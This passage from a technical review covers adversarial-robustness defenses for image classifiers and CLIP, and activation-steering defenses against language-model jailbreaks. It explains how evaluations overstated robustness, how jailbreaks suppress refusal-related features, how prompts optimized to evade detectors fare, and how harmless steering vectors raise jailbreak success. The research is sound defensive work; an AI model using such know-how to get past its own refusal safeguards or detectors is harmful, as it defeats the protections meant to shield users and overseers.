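until time 5, when the classifier reads its position. Training shapes F so that points near certain stable positions move toward them. In the simplest stable case, dz/dt = c − z, the distance to c shrinks to less than 1% of its starting value by time 5. This removes small disturbances, but it can't help if the attack has already moved the features close to a position that belongs to the wrong class.

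The SODEF paper reported that the method raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 53.7% to 57.8%. On 1,000 images, the audit measured 53.9% without SODEF and 52.2% with it. The result was similar on a larger network, for which the paper reported an increase from 66.6% to 71.3% and the audit measured 64.2% with SODEF.

### How the attacks fell short

The SODEF figures were inflated largely because AutoAttack normally returns the original image if its attack fails or if the network already misclassified that image. SODEF's developers ran AutoAttack on the undefended network and passed the results to the defended one. The attack failed on more than half of the images, so SODEF received clean versions of those. When Croce and colleagues repeated this test, SODEF appeared to have 60.9% robust accuracy. They got 52.2% when they instead passed on the most damaging version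 of each image, even if it hadn't fooled the undefended network. Such images often lie close to the boundary between two classes, where a small change made by the defense can move them across it.

Anti-adv takes two gradient steps that change the image to raise the network's confidence in the class it already predicts. It looked strong because this makes the network's scores nearly flat, which hinders attacks that follow them. But the steps almost never change the prediction, so Anti-adv has the same weakness as an output edit that preserves labels. After 10,000 queries, the label-only attack RayS left robust accuracy at 66.6% with or without the defense. Adversarial examples made on the undefended network left it at 63.7% in both cases.

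Other tests used inaccurate gradients. ADP makes ten copies of an image, adds random noise to each, cleans them with a second network and averages the predictions. Its developers' strongest attack ignored the cleaning steps when computing gradients. Croce and colleagues computed gradients through those steps and averaged them over 200 runs to reduce the effect of the noise. Ten steps of this attack halved the reported accuracy.

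Some of the original papers contained warning signs. In the SOAP experiments, an attack that takes one large step often did more damage than one that takes many small steps, which suggests that the many-step attack, normally the stronger of the two, wasn't working properly. Contrastive reversal had 67.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but only 63.8% under an older, usually weaker attack. Croce and colleagues recommend checking gradient attacks against query-based ones and designing at least one attack for the specific defense.

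### Where the extra time goes

Much of the overhead comes from the number of passes. Hedge Defense takes 20 gradient steps, so it needs 21 forward and 20 backward passes. SOAP takes five steps, but it repeats them for 11 limits on how far it may change the image, and each step processes two altered copies. It therefore needs 110 forward and 110 backward passes before the final prediction. ADP needs ten passes through the classifier and another 200 through the network that cleans the image.

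Closed-loop control took 59 times as long as ordinary inference, which is more than its nine passes explain. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward one, so the nine passes should take only about 13 times as long. The rebuilding step at every layer adds work, and a network as small as ResNet-20 runs so quickly that any software overhead makes a large difference to the ratio. Croce and colleagues caution that their timings also depend on the hardware and the implementation.

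These delays affect testing a defense as well as using it. A 1,000-step attack on a defense that is 500 times slower than the original network takes as much computation as 500,000 steps against the original, so a defender might stop testing too early. Croce and colleagues also see a possible benefit, if a defense could add more computation for attackers than for the defender.

### Keeping only the neurons for the guessed class

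Kulkarni and Weng designed their input-dependent mask, Interpretability-Guided Defense (IG-Defense), with the audit's criticisms in mind. It needs no gradient steps at query time. The defense is based on how attacks change neuron activations. On average across five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, successful attacks lowered the activations of neurons important to the correct class by 33% and raised those of neurons important to the wrongly predicted class by the same amount. A mask that keeps only the correct class's neurons would block that increase, but the defender doesn't know the correct class and has to guess it.

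The defender first ranks the neurons at one layer, usually the last hidden one, by their importance to each class. The defender can remove each neuron in turn and measure how much the class's average score falls, which took 28 minutes for 512 neurons. A faster method, which took two minutes, compares each neuron's activations with how well a separate model, CLIP, matches the same images to the class name. The defender then records the top neurons in a table m, with a row for each neuron and a column for each class. An entry is 1 if the neuron is among the k most important for that class, and 0 otherwise.

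Each query then takes two forward passes:

1. The defense adds random noise v to the image and computes ŷ = softmax(f(x + v)/τ), its guess at the class.
2. It runs the original image, multiplies the features A(x) by the mask mŷ, and passes the result to the remaining layers.

With τ at 0.01, even a small lead in the scores produces a confident guess. For example, if the top two classes score 2.00 and 1.95, the first gets a probability of over 99%. The mask therefore keeps almost exactly k neurons. Kulkarni and Weng kept 50 of 512 or 640 neurons on the CIFAR datasets and 750 of 2,048 on ImageNet.

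Kulkarni and Weng report average gains in robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 2.6 points on CIFAR-10, 4.9 on CIFAR-100 and 2.8 on ImageNet. The audit had found AutoAttack unreliable for this kind of defense, so they also ran a stricter test that combines nine attacks and counts an image as robust only if all nine fail. Three of the attacks target the defended network, and the other six use adversarial examples made on the original one. The table shows the percent accuracy before and after adding the defense, using the slower ranking method. The attack limit was 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet.

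| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | All nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 85.4 / 85.2 | 56.2 / 59.6 | 56.1 / 57.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.7 / 85.2 | 52.5 / 54.5 | 52.5 / 53.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 65.5 / 65.4 | 27.7 / 32.6 | 27.6 / 28.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.1 / 64.1 | 34.6 / 37.4 | 34.6 / 35.5 |

IG-Defense's average gain under all nine attacks was about 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and less than 1 point on ImageNet, with little or no loss of clean accuracy but twice the running time. In the same test on three CIFAR-10 networks, Hedge Defense, SODEF and Anti-adv changed robust accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.5 points, which supports the audit's conclusion. IG-Defense did better than all three, but its gain was similar to what RFI achieved on its best models with a fixed projection and no extra running time.

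The remaining gain also depends on the noise in the first pass. Without noise, the mask raised the WideResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack from 56.2% to 58.6%, but left its accuracy under all nine attacks at 56.1%. An adversarial example made on the original network makes the first guess wrong, so the mask keeps the wrong class's neurons, but noise can sometimes correct the guess.

An attacker could therefore try to fool the noisy first pass directly. A single noisy pass without a mask had 56.14% accuracy under the nine attacks, almost the same as the original network. If examples that fool that pass also fool the full defense, most of the 1.8-point gain could disappear. The published tests didn't include this attack. It might not work every time, because the defense draws new noise for every query.

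### CLIPure and the missing gradients

CLIP consists of one network that turns images into feature vectors, called embeddings, and another that does the same for text. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the caption whose embedding points in the most similar direction. The defender can therefore correct the classification of an attacked image by changing the direction of a single vector, the image's embedding.

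CLIPure does this by moving the image's embedding toward regions that it considers more likely for clean images. Its steps are:

1. Run the image through the encoder and scale its embedding to a length of 1. Call the result u.
2. Estimate how likely u is, as log p(u).
3. Replace u with u + η∇log p(u), where η is the step size, and scale it to length 1 again.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, ten times in all, and classify the result.

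CLIPure has two versions. CLIPure-Diff estimates the likelihood with a diffusion model trained on CLIP embeddings, while CLIPure-Cos uses the similarity between u and the embedding of a caption with no class name, "a photo of a." Both need only one pass through the image encoder. CLIPure-Cos takes 1.14 times as long as CLIP because its ten updates are simple arithmetic on a single vector. CLIPure-Diff takes about 28 times as long as CLIP because it runs the diffusion model for every update.

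The original tests used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 steps of APGD, the main gradient attack in AutoAttack, with the usual limit of 8 steps per color value. The results were far better than those of any adversarially trained network. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, then corrected an error in how the attack computed its gradients, with these results:

| Method | Time per query | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, original test | Robust accuracy, corrected test |
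|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1× | 95.2% | 0.0% | – |
| CLIPure-Cos | 1.14× | 95.6% | 91.1% | 0.0% |
| CLIPure-Diff | 27.8× | 95.2% | 88.0% | 0.0% |

The error came from a default setting in PyTorch, the software used for the tests. Each of CLIPure's updates already contains a gradient, so an attacker who wants to know how a change to the image affects the final embedding has to differentiate that gradient again. If the defense minimizes a loss L, one update is z′ = z − η∇L(z), and its derivative is

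dz′/dz = I − η∇²L(z).

Here I is the identity matrix, and ∇²L describes how the gradient changes as z moves. By default, PyTorch treats the inner gradient as a constant, which removes the second term. The attacker then assumes that the correction stays the same however the image changes. With CLIPure-Cos's step size of 30, the missing term is large. Closed-loop control failed against an attack that treated its offsets as constants, while CLIPure appeared strong against a similar simplification. The result of one approximate attack is therefore weak evidence of how a defense would perform against another.

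CLIPure's developers have since confirmed the error. They also ran Square attack, which needs no gradients. CLIPure-Cos kept less than 4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as CLIP with no defense. CLIPure-Diff kept 74.6%, but a gradient attack that skips the purification steps cut its accuracy to 0.1%. CLIPure-Diff draws random noise for each update, so it may hinder Square attack much as other randomized defenses do.

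The developers also found that CLIPure-Cos had such high clean accuracy because its step size is so large that it overshoots. If an image's embedding starts 75 degrees from that of the blank caption, the first update turns it by 88 degrees, past the caption to 13 degrees on the other side. The second turns it back by 82 degrees, to 69 degrees from the caption. After an even number of updates, the embedding ends up roughly where it started, so the defense has little effect on clean or attacked images.

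### Features or pixels

The case for CLIPure rested partly on the claim that an attack is easier to undo in a small feature space than in an image. Xu and Sun (2025) repeat this argument in *Navigating the Trade-off*, a review of eight papers that predates the corrected results. An image has a huge number of pixel values, and most combinations of them don't form a recognizable picture, so it is hard to model which images are likely. CLIP's feature space has far fewer dimensions, and its directions correspond more closely to meaning. CLIPure's developers also found that their likelihood estimates separated clean images from adversarial ones much better in this space than in pixel space.

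Working in feature space does take much less computation, so that part of the claim is true. In the developers' timings, DiffPure, which cleans the image itself with a diffusion model, took over 6,000 times as long as CLIP. But even if a likelihood estimate separates existing adversarial examples from clean images, an attacker can still look for new ones with likely embeddings. A fast correction also speeds up this search, because the attacker has to run the correction thousands of times.

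The argument also leaves out an advantage of cleaning the pixels. The attacker is allowed to change each color value only slightly, so an attacked photograph of a cat still looks like a cat, and a method that cleans the image can use that evidence. Changes to the embedding are not limited in this way. A tiny change in the pixels may make the cat's embedding indistinguishable from a dog's, and then no edit at that layer can help.

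The adaptive tests by Wesego and Rooshenas fit this explanation. They attacked several image-cleaning methods on CIFAR-10, using a classifier with no adversarial training. DiffPure had 51.3% robust accuracy. Their own method, TARO, combines a diffusion model's estimates at several noise levels. It had 88.3% robust accuracy under an attack with simplified gradients, but 71.1% when the attack used gradients from the full cleaning process. A version of TARO that also uses a model of typical attacks had 87.5%, though on only 128 images.

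These results favor correcting the pixels, but they don't show that doing so is safe. A different attack, which makes smooth changes that a diffusion model tends to preserve, reduced the accuracy of one version of DiffPure to 0%. The 87.5% may also be too high, since it was measured with a version of AutoAttack. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) notes that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion-based defenses, and instead uses a 200-step attack that averages its gradients over 20 random draws.

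### Higher accuracy under attack than without one

Newer defenses for CLIP correct the embedding without computing any gradients. They compare the image with altered copies of itself, since flipping or rotating an adversarial image often weakens the attack. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, use one flipped copy and four rotated ones. If z is the original embedding and d is the average shift from it to the copies' embeddings, the corrected embedding is

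z + 7d.

The defense applies this correction only if the five shifts point in similar directions, a pattern Su and Balogh found to be typical of attacked images. Their published formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would push the embedding away from the copies, so it probably contains a sign error. The six forward passes took 18.4 seconds for 1,000 images, compared with 3.6 seconds for CLIP alone and 916 seconds for R-TPT, a defense that adjusts the text prompt for every image.

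Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *AGC*, make copies by changing the perspective and average their embeddings to get an anchor. If θ is the angle between z and the anchor, and w is the direction at right angles to z that leads toward the anchor, the corrected embedding is

cos(βθ)z + sin(βθ)w.

A β of 1 moves the embedding to the anchor, and a larger β moves it past the anchor. The defense sets β separately for each image and makes it larger when the copies are far from the original but close to one another.

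The table compares the accuracy reported for both methods on clean images and under attack, in percent, for the same version of CLIP. The attacker could change each color value by up to 4 steps out of 255, which reduced the undefended model's accuracy to 0% on all four datasets.

| Dataset | ATAC, clean | ATAC, attacked | AGC, clean | AGC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 85.2 | 87.5 | 84.1 | 94.0 |
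| Cars | 51.4 | 70.8 | 62.2 | 87.4 |
| Aircraft | 19.7 | 50.0 | 19.9 | 56.1 |
| Satellite images | 37.3 | 66.6 | 30.0 | 93.4 |

In every row, the defended model is more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. On the satellite images, an attacker facing AGC would do far better by submitting the original photographs, which the model gets right only 30.0% of the time.

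The likely explanation is that the attack reveals the correct label by using it to push the embedding away from the correct class. The altered copies undo part of that push, so the shift toward them points back at the correct class. A large step in that direction can lead CLIP to classify the image correctly even if it would have misclassified the clean version. Su and Balogh acknowledge that ATAC exploits a flaw in attacks that aim for any wrong answer instead of a particular one. They report that ATAC still outperforms other defenses when they remove the flaw, but they describe its robustness to adaptive attacks only as "nontrivial".

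Tests of this kind are common for CLIP. According to *Beyond False Stability* (2026), the standard procedure is to attack the original model and then pass the images to the defended one. The paper argues that this is realistic because CLIP's weights are public and an attacker may not know what a company has added. That reasonably describes some attackers, but closed-loop control and SODEF also looked effective in tests like this. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) found that even under this procedure, existing defenses degrade sharply as attacks get stronger. It attributes this to corrections that don't match what each image needs, and proposes setting the strength of the correction by how much more the image's features move under strong noise than under weak noise.

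## Steering language models to resist jailbreaks

A defender who corrects CLIP's features changes only one vector per image, whereas a jailbreak can affect a language model's features at many tokens and layers. Even so, the most common feature edit against jailbreaks simply adds the same vector to every token's features at a chosen layer.

Most language models are transformers, which keep a running feature vector for each token, called the residual stream. Skip connections add each layer's update to this vector, so later layers receive the sum of all earlier layers' updates, plus anything a defender has added.

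### Finding and adding a steering vector

To find a steering vector, the defender runs the model on two sets of prompts, such as ones it refuses and ones it answers, and subtracts the average features:

v = (average features on the first set) − (average features on the second set).

While the model runs, the defender changes the features h at the chosen layer to

h + αv,

where α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model toward the behavior in the first set. The fitting takes only averages, but the defender still has to search for a good layer and strength.

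Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages the differences in activations between matched pairs of prompts. In its original form, each pair contains the same multiple-choice question with two opposite answers, so the subtraction cancels what the prompts share, such as the topic.

Earlier work had found that CAA helps with some behaviors and not others. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied CAA on 36 sets of two-choice questions with Llama-2-7B-Chat. The vectors were more reliable when the differences within individual pairs pointed in similar directions and when the two sets of features were well separated along v. A defender can check both conditions before using a vector.

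Where the defender measures the features also matters. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, compared a refusal direction measured in the output of an attention block, before the model adds it to the residual stream, with one measured in the residual stream itself. On Mistral-7B, an attack that dictates how the reply should begin succeeded 98% of the time without a defense. Steering by the same amount reduced this to 15% with the first direction and 48% with the second. Adding the first direction to the residual stream instead gave a success rate of 23%, within sampling error of 15%.

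### Why constant steering disturbs harmless requests

Suppose a model refuses whenever its features exceed 5 along the refusal direction, and the defense adds 3 along that direction for every prompt. These numbers are invented.

| Prompt | Before | After | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 7 | 10 | refuses |
| Same request in a jailbreak | 3 | 6 | refuses |
| How to kill a computer process | 4 | 7 | refuses |
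| A soup recipe | 0 | 3 | answers |

The edit stops the jailbreak, but the model also refuses the question about the computer process. Along this direction, adding 3 to every prompt is the same as lowering the refusal threshold from 5 to 2. The harmless question starts closer to the threshold than the jailbreak does, so any α large enough to block the jailbreak also blocks the harmless question. A vector measured from real prompts also affects other abilities, such as following instructions.

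Gating adds the steering vector only when a detector flags the prompt. The detector can use directions other than the steering vector, and these may separate jailbreaks from harmless questions. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced this approach as CAST. In one 32-billion-parameter model, CAST checks the prompt at layer 7 and steers layers 36 to 61. *AlphaSteer* (2025) replaces the on/off switch with a learned edit that stays close to zero on harmless prompts. Activation capping is also selective, changing only features beyond a threshold, and Russinovich's CounterSteer changes only tokens from tools.

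Bosco and Srinivasan measured the gate's effect on Falcon-Mamba-7B, a language model that uses a recurrent state instead of attention. The first three numeric columns give attack success.

| Defense | Dictated opening | Role-play | Fictional framing | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 81.5% | 87.0% | 12.0% |
| Constant steering | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 86.0% |
| Gated steering | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 12.0% |

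The gate removed all the extra refusals without weakening the protection, but the harmless prompts came from the same distribution as those used to train the detector. On a harder, unfamiliar set, the gated model refused 46.3% of harmless prompts. Bosco and Srinivasan also tried returning a fixed refusal message whenever the detector fired, and this worked equally well against attacks. Most of the protection therefore came from the detector, and a filter using it would have protected the model just as well.

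### How CC-Delta chooses its vector

Another way to reduce the side effects is to choose a more precise vector. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, do this with a method called Context-Conditioned Delta Steering, or CC-Delta. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a feature vector h as a much longer list z and then rebuilds h from it:

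z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, the autoencoder turns 4,096 features into about 131,000 sparse features. Ordinary features tend to mix many concepts, but each sparse feature would ideally track only one. If so, the defender could shift only the few that jailbreaks affect.

CC-Delta works as follows:

1. Take a harmful request and the same request wrapped in a jailbreak text, and find the tokens of the request in both. Earlier text influences each token's features, so the same words have different features in the two prompts.
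2. Encode these tokens with the autoencoder and average each sparse feature over them. Subtract the average in the jailbreak from the average in the plain request.
3. Discard any sparse feature that changes in more than 95% of pairs, since it probably reflects the formatting of the jailbreaks. Test whether each remaining one consistently rises or falls across the pairs, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. A correction for the number of tests aims to keep false discoveries to about 5% of those selected.
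4. Rank the remaining sparse features by the size of their median change divided by its standard deviation, and keep the top n.
5. While the model runs, add α times the average change to each selected sparse feature, then convert the result back to ordinary features.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the top-ranked sparse feature had an average activation of 11.9 on plain harmful requests and 2.7 on the same words inside a jailbreak. All of the top 25 features were weaker inside jailbreaks, and 19 never activated there. These jailbreaks therefore seem to suppress features that the plain request would activate, and the edit restores them. The features are hard to interpret. The top one responds to text about free speech and assembly, while the second has no clear pattern.

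The autoencoder doesn't rebuild h perfectly, so CC-Delta adds the reconstruction error back. If s is the shift to the sparse features, the edited vector is

W_dec(z + s) + b_dec + (h − W_dec z − b_dec) = h + W_dec s.

The last term is the same for every input, so the defender can compute it once and run the model without the autoencoder. This cut the time for the edit from 0.9–2.2 milliseconds per token to less than 0.08.

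The finished defense has the same form as CAA, so it also shifts harmless and harmful prompts by the same amount. The defender could merge it into a bias if CC-Delta did not skip special tokens, such as those that mark the start of a turn. CC-Delta searches over only the layer, n and α, but it needs a pretrained autoencoder. The one for Llama has over a billion weights. For Qwen2.5-7B, an autoencoder was available at only one layer.

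### CC-Delta, CAA and two fine-tuning methods

Assogba and colleagues tested CC-Delta on four models and 13 jailbreaks. Twelve of the jailbreaks apply a fixed method to each harmful request, six by wrapping it in other text and six by rewriting it. The thirteenth, PAIR, revises each prompt in response to the model's replies. They fitted CC-Delta to 2,020 pairs from five of the wrapping jailbreaks and tested it on 4,848 new prompts from all 12 fixed jailbreaks.

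The safety score was 100% minus the average harmfulness of the replies, as rated by two automated judges. MMLU measured general knowledge, and IFEval measured how well the model followed instructions. A language model also rated the fluency of replies to the original harmful requests.

For the comparison with dense steering, which works on the ordinary features, they adapted CAA to use the same kinds of prompts and the same layer as CC-Delta. They also included two methods that train toward a goal defined on the features but store the result in the weights:

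- Circuit Breakers fine-tunes the model so that its features on harmful content point at right angles to the original ones, which disrupts the reply. It also trains the features on ordinary text to stay close to the originals.
- Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for small changes to the features that make the model give a harmful answer, then trains the weights to give a harmless one anyway. This resembles the neural polarizer's search for imitation triggers, but it changes features instead of pixels.

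Both train only LoRA weights. Judging by the layer sizes, LAT trains about 130 million of them on Llama-3.1-8B. The defender can merge these into the original weights, but must retrain to adjust the strength.

The table gives safety, IFEval and fluency, in that order, as percentages. The scores for CAA and CC-Delta come from each method's safest setting that lowered no ability score by more than 10 points. The reminder is a short instruction in the prompt to behave responsibly.

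| Defense | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 / 65.7 / 100 | 56.2 / 81.1 / 100 | 67.5 / 84.5 / 99.8 | 53.3 / 80.2 / 99.8 |
| Reminder | 60.1 / 67.7 / 100 | 63.8 / 80.6 / 100 | 77.3 / 84.8 / 100 | 64.1 / 82.0 / 100 |
| CAA | 60.4 / 55.9 / 99.9 | 70.1 / 73.1 / 100 | 67.4 / 84.4 / 99.9 | 57.3 / 71.5 / 97.3 |
| CC-Delta | 63.3 / 56.4 / 100 | 70.5 / 71.9 / 99.9 | 74.1 / 77.7 / 95.9 | 70.4 / 72.8 / 92.0 |
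| Circuit Breakers | 83.2 / 46.3 / 0.9 | 87.4 / 35.0 / 3.3 | 74.3 / 85.3 / 99.4 | 86.2 / 77.0 / 1.9 |
| LAT | 91.3 / 44.6 / 95.2 | 99.3 / 25.7 / 86.1 | 99.8 / 17.4 / 31.6 | 79.5 / 76.5 / 100 |

CC-Delta was clearly safer than CAA on Llama and Qwen, but the two were nearly tied on Gemma-2-9B. LinearAcT, another dense method, was nearly as safe as CC-Delta on Qwen, at 68.8%, and scored slightly better on IFEval and fluency. CC-Delta lowered scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, by at most 2.6 points. Its main drawback was worse instruction following. On Llama, the reminder beat CC-Delta on every measure and needed no access to the features.

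LAT was safer than CC-Delta on all four models at these settings. On Qwen, it also had better IFEval and fluency scores, though its MMLU score was one point lower. On the other three models, LAT badly damaged instruction following, lowering IFEval scores by 21 to 67 points. Strengthening CC-Delta can raise safety to about 99%, but fluency then falls below 20% on every model. Assogba and colleagues write that CC-Delta matches LAT's safety on Llama with much better utility. That can't be true of CC-Delta's strongest setting, where its three ability scores averaged 31.2%, compared with 35.9% for LAT.

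The fluency scores are unfair to Circuit Breakers because the judge rated replies to harmful requests, and the method is meant to disrupt those replies. On Qwen, its fluency was 1.9%, but IFEval fell by only 3.2 points and MMLU by 1.1. Circuit Breakers did harm the two Gemma models, whose IFEval scores fell by 19 and 46 points. On Llama, it was as safe as CC-Delta and better on all three ability scores.

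The training data also differed. Circuit Breakers and LAT used their original datasets, which were about twice as large as CC-Delta's, but CC-Delta trained on five of the 12 attacks in the test. The comparison can't show whether storing the change in the weights is better or worse than editing the features.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method closer to CC-Delta. The method trains the model to keep its activations consistent whether or not a jailbreak surrounds a request. It cut the success rate of fixed jailbreak templates from 62.6% to 0% on Qwen3-8B and from 73.5% to 11.2% on a small Gemma 4 model.

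### What made CC-Delta work

Matching the tokens and testing the sparse features both helped. When Assogba and colleagues removed either step on Llama, the trade-off between safety and ability got worse. When they removed both, the model became safe but nearly useless. Matching the tokens didn't help CAA, whose safety stopped improving as the steering strength increased. Good results often required changing tens to hundreds of sparse features, which may explain why earlier attempts that changed only a handful worked poorly.

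CC-Delta also beat CAA on attacks that were not used to fit either method. PAIR was much harder to stop. The table shows safety under PAIR when the defender allows each ability score to fall by at most 10 or 25 points. The filter is OpenAI's moderation service, applied to the prompts.

| Model | None | CAA, 10 | CC-Delta, 10 | CAA, 25 | CC-Delta, 25 | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 22.0% | 24.4% | 29.6% | 48.4% | 67.5% | 39.1% |
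| Gemma-2-9B | 19.4% | 21.8% | 25.2% | 22.4% | 34.1% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 18.3% | 32.0% | 18.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3% | 21.1% | 36.4% | 27.5% | 62.9% | 39.4% |

With the 10-point limit, the filter was safer than CC-Delta on every model. It was also safer against the 12 fixed attacks, at 79% to 84%. The filter leaves the model's abilities unchanged, although the researchers didn't count the harmless prompts it would block. CC-Delta did much better than the filter on three models when the defender accepted a larger loss of ability. PAIR adapts to the model's replies, but it isn't designed around the steering vector, so an attacker who knew the vector could succeed more often.

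### Adjusting a layer's own update

Target-free Entropy-guided Residual Modulation (*TERM*; Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a defense that doesn't need a refusal direction. It weakens or reverses the update that one layer adds to the residual stream. The size of this change depends on the entropy of the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The entropy is 0 if all the attention is on one token and 1 if it is spread evenly.

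TERM first measures the average entropy at the end of the prompt. For each new token, it then:

1. Measures the entropy over the most recent tokens, and subtracts the prompt's value and a small margin.
2. Divides the result by its typical recent size and converts it to a number η between 0 and 1.
3. Updates a running average, C ← ρC + (1 − ρ)η, where ρ controls how quickly old values fade.
4. Computes ω = 1 − βC, with a minimum of −1, and multiplies the layer's update by ω for the most recent tokens.

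If β were 2, a C of 0.1 would leave 80% of the update, a C of 0.5 would remove it, and a C of 0.8 would reverse it at 60% strength. The edit is computed separately for each input, but it needs no gradients or second run of the model.

Dang and colleagues tested TERM on seven kinds of jailbreak and two sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The table gives the average percentages of attacks stopped and harmless prompts refused, in that order. Among steering methods, AdaSteer came closest to TERM.

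| Defense | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 / 5.6 | 41.4 / 5.0 | 30.3 / 13.7 |
| CAST | 63.4 / 5.0 | 42.0 / 4.4 | 34.1 / 18.1 |
| AdaSteer | 91.9 / 2.1 | 91.7 / 8.9 | 85.9 / 7.2 |
| TERM | 97.0 / 1.4 | 98.4 / 0.6 | 89.3 / 6.8 |

TERM stopped the most attacks and caused the fewest needless refusals on all three models. In a test of general instruction following, a judge preferred the defended model's replies to the undefended model's about half the time. With TERM, Llama generated 45 tokens per second, 94.3% of its undefended speed.

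TERM's results on newer models were less impressive. It raised the share of attacks stopped from 44.6% to 87.0% on Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 66.7% to 68.4% on Qwen3-8B. On Qwen3-14B, it raised the share from 72.7% to 79.1% but also raised needless refusals from 2.9% to 7.4%.

It isn't obvious why reversing a layer's update should make a model refuse harmful requests in particular. Dang and colleagues measured a refusal direction afterward and found that the edit moved the features of jailbreaks toward it and those of harmless prompts away from it. In tests with parts of the method removed, TERM stopped only 41.7% of attacks on Llama when ω couldn't go below zero. Without the comparison with the prompt's entropy, it still stopped 93.7%, but the model refused 77.8% of harmless prompts.

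TERM also has more settings than a steering vector. The defender chooses the layer, six control values and the lengths of four windows of tokens, although performance on Llama changed little when the researchers varied five of the control values. The researchers did not test adaptive or multi-turn attacks. An attacker who knew the rule could try to write a prompt with high entropy at the end, so that TERM would measure a smaller rise during the reply.

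### When harmless steering weakens refusals

Developers also use steering to make models more useful, and this can undo some of their safety training. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two steering vectors made entirely from harmless data. One made the model more willing to comply, to reduce needless refusals. The other made it answer in JSON, a format that other programs can read. The attacker could only send prompts and had no control over the steering.

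Both vectors worked as intended. On Gemma-7B, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless prompts from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised valid output from 69% to 81%. But both also made the models less safe, even when a harmful request used no jailbreak. The compliance vector raised the success rate of such requests from 2% to 38.5% on Llama-3-8B, and the JSON vector raised it from 0% to 11.5% on Llama-2-7B.

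The vectors also made jailbreaks more effective. An automated attack that combines several persuasion strategies succeeded 77% of the time against the original Llama-2-7B, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. PAIR's success rate rose from 10% to 14% with the JSON vector and 20% with the compliance vector, but this test used only 50 requests, so the JSON increase is just two extra successes.

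Xiong and colleagues suggest that steering changes the first few tokens of a reply, which usually commit it to helping or refusing. Consistent with this, the steered and original models differed most on those tokens. Requiring a reply to start with a JSON bracket prevents the model from opening with a refusal.

Steering may also cause later layers to classify harmful requests as harmless. If a model detects harm using a weighted sum w · h of its features h, adding αv to h changes that sum by α(w · v). The sum stays the same only if v is at right angles to w, and a vector built for another purpose need not be. Either vector moved about 60% of harmful prompts to the harmless side of a two-dimensional map of the features. Such maps distort distances, so this is weaker evidence than the change in the replies.

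As a partial remedy, Xiong and colleagues included harmful prompts when fitting the compliance vector, and early results showed lower attack success and similar usefulness. The three models are old, so newer ones may be less affected. A developer who adds any steering vector should still repeat the safety tests with it switched on, even if another vector already defends the model.

### New prompts and stronger attackers

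A defender fits a steering vector to one set of prompts and then uses it on many others. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) set each vector's strength once and then changed the prompts. In its refusal test, adding a role or rewording the template changed the average probability of the desired answer by −5 to +13 percentage points for the two main methods, CAA and ITI. Encoding the prompt in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, was far more damaging. With CAA on Llama-2-7B, it lowered the probability from 77% to 51%, about the same as guessing between two answers.

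The Base64 result may be partly due to small models failing to read the encoded question. The benchmark also uses multiple-choice questions, which are a poor substitute for a jailbreak. Even so, only one of the eight method-model combinations in the refusal test met the benchmark's standard for robustness, and none met its standard for control on ordinary prompts.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods for making two Gemma 2 models express a chosen concept. No activation steering method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without causing more side effects. They then took vectors fitted on English and tested them in four other languages. With a vector computed as a simple difference of averages on the smaller model, the intended effect hardly changed, but the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 to 0.61 on a two-point scale, and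 the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. With the prompt, the loss of relevance grew from 0.11 to 0.20 and fluency barely changed. These tests weren't about refusal, but they suggest that a defender who checks only whether a vector still works in a new language could miss most of the damage.

Attackers with access to a model's internals can do much more than reword a prompt. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes earlier attacks that made harmful prompts' features look ordinary to detectors, and another attack that succeeded every time against both released Circuit Breakers models. Bosco and Srinivasan tested their gate against prompts optimized to evade its detector. On Falcon-Mamba, the detector still flagged all 100 prompts, and only 1% of the attacks succeeded. The same attack weakened the detector on a transformer, the type of model that most defenders use.

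## Feature edits, fine-tuning and filters tested on the same prompt injections

Most tests of jailbreak defenses compare steering methods with one another and with one or two alternatives. Russinovich, of Microsoft, made a broader comparison for prompt injection in September 2026, using the same attacks to test CounterSteer, warning prompts, text filters, a fine-tuned model and two other defenses that use a model's internal features.

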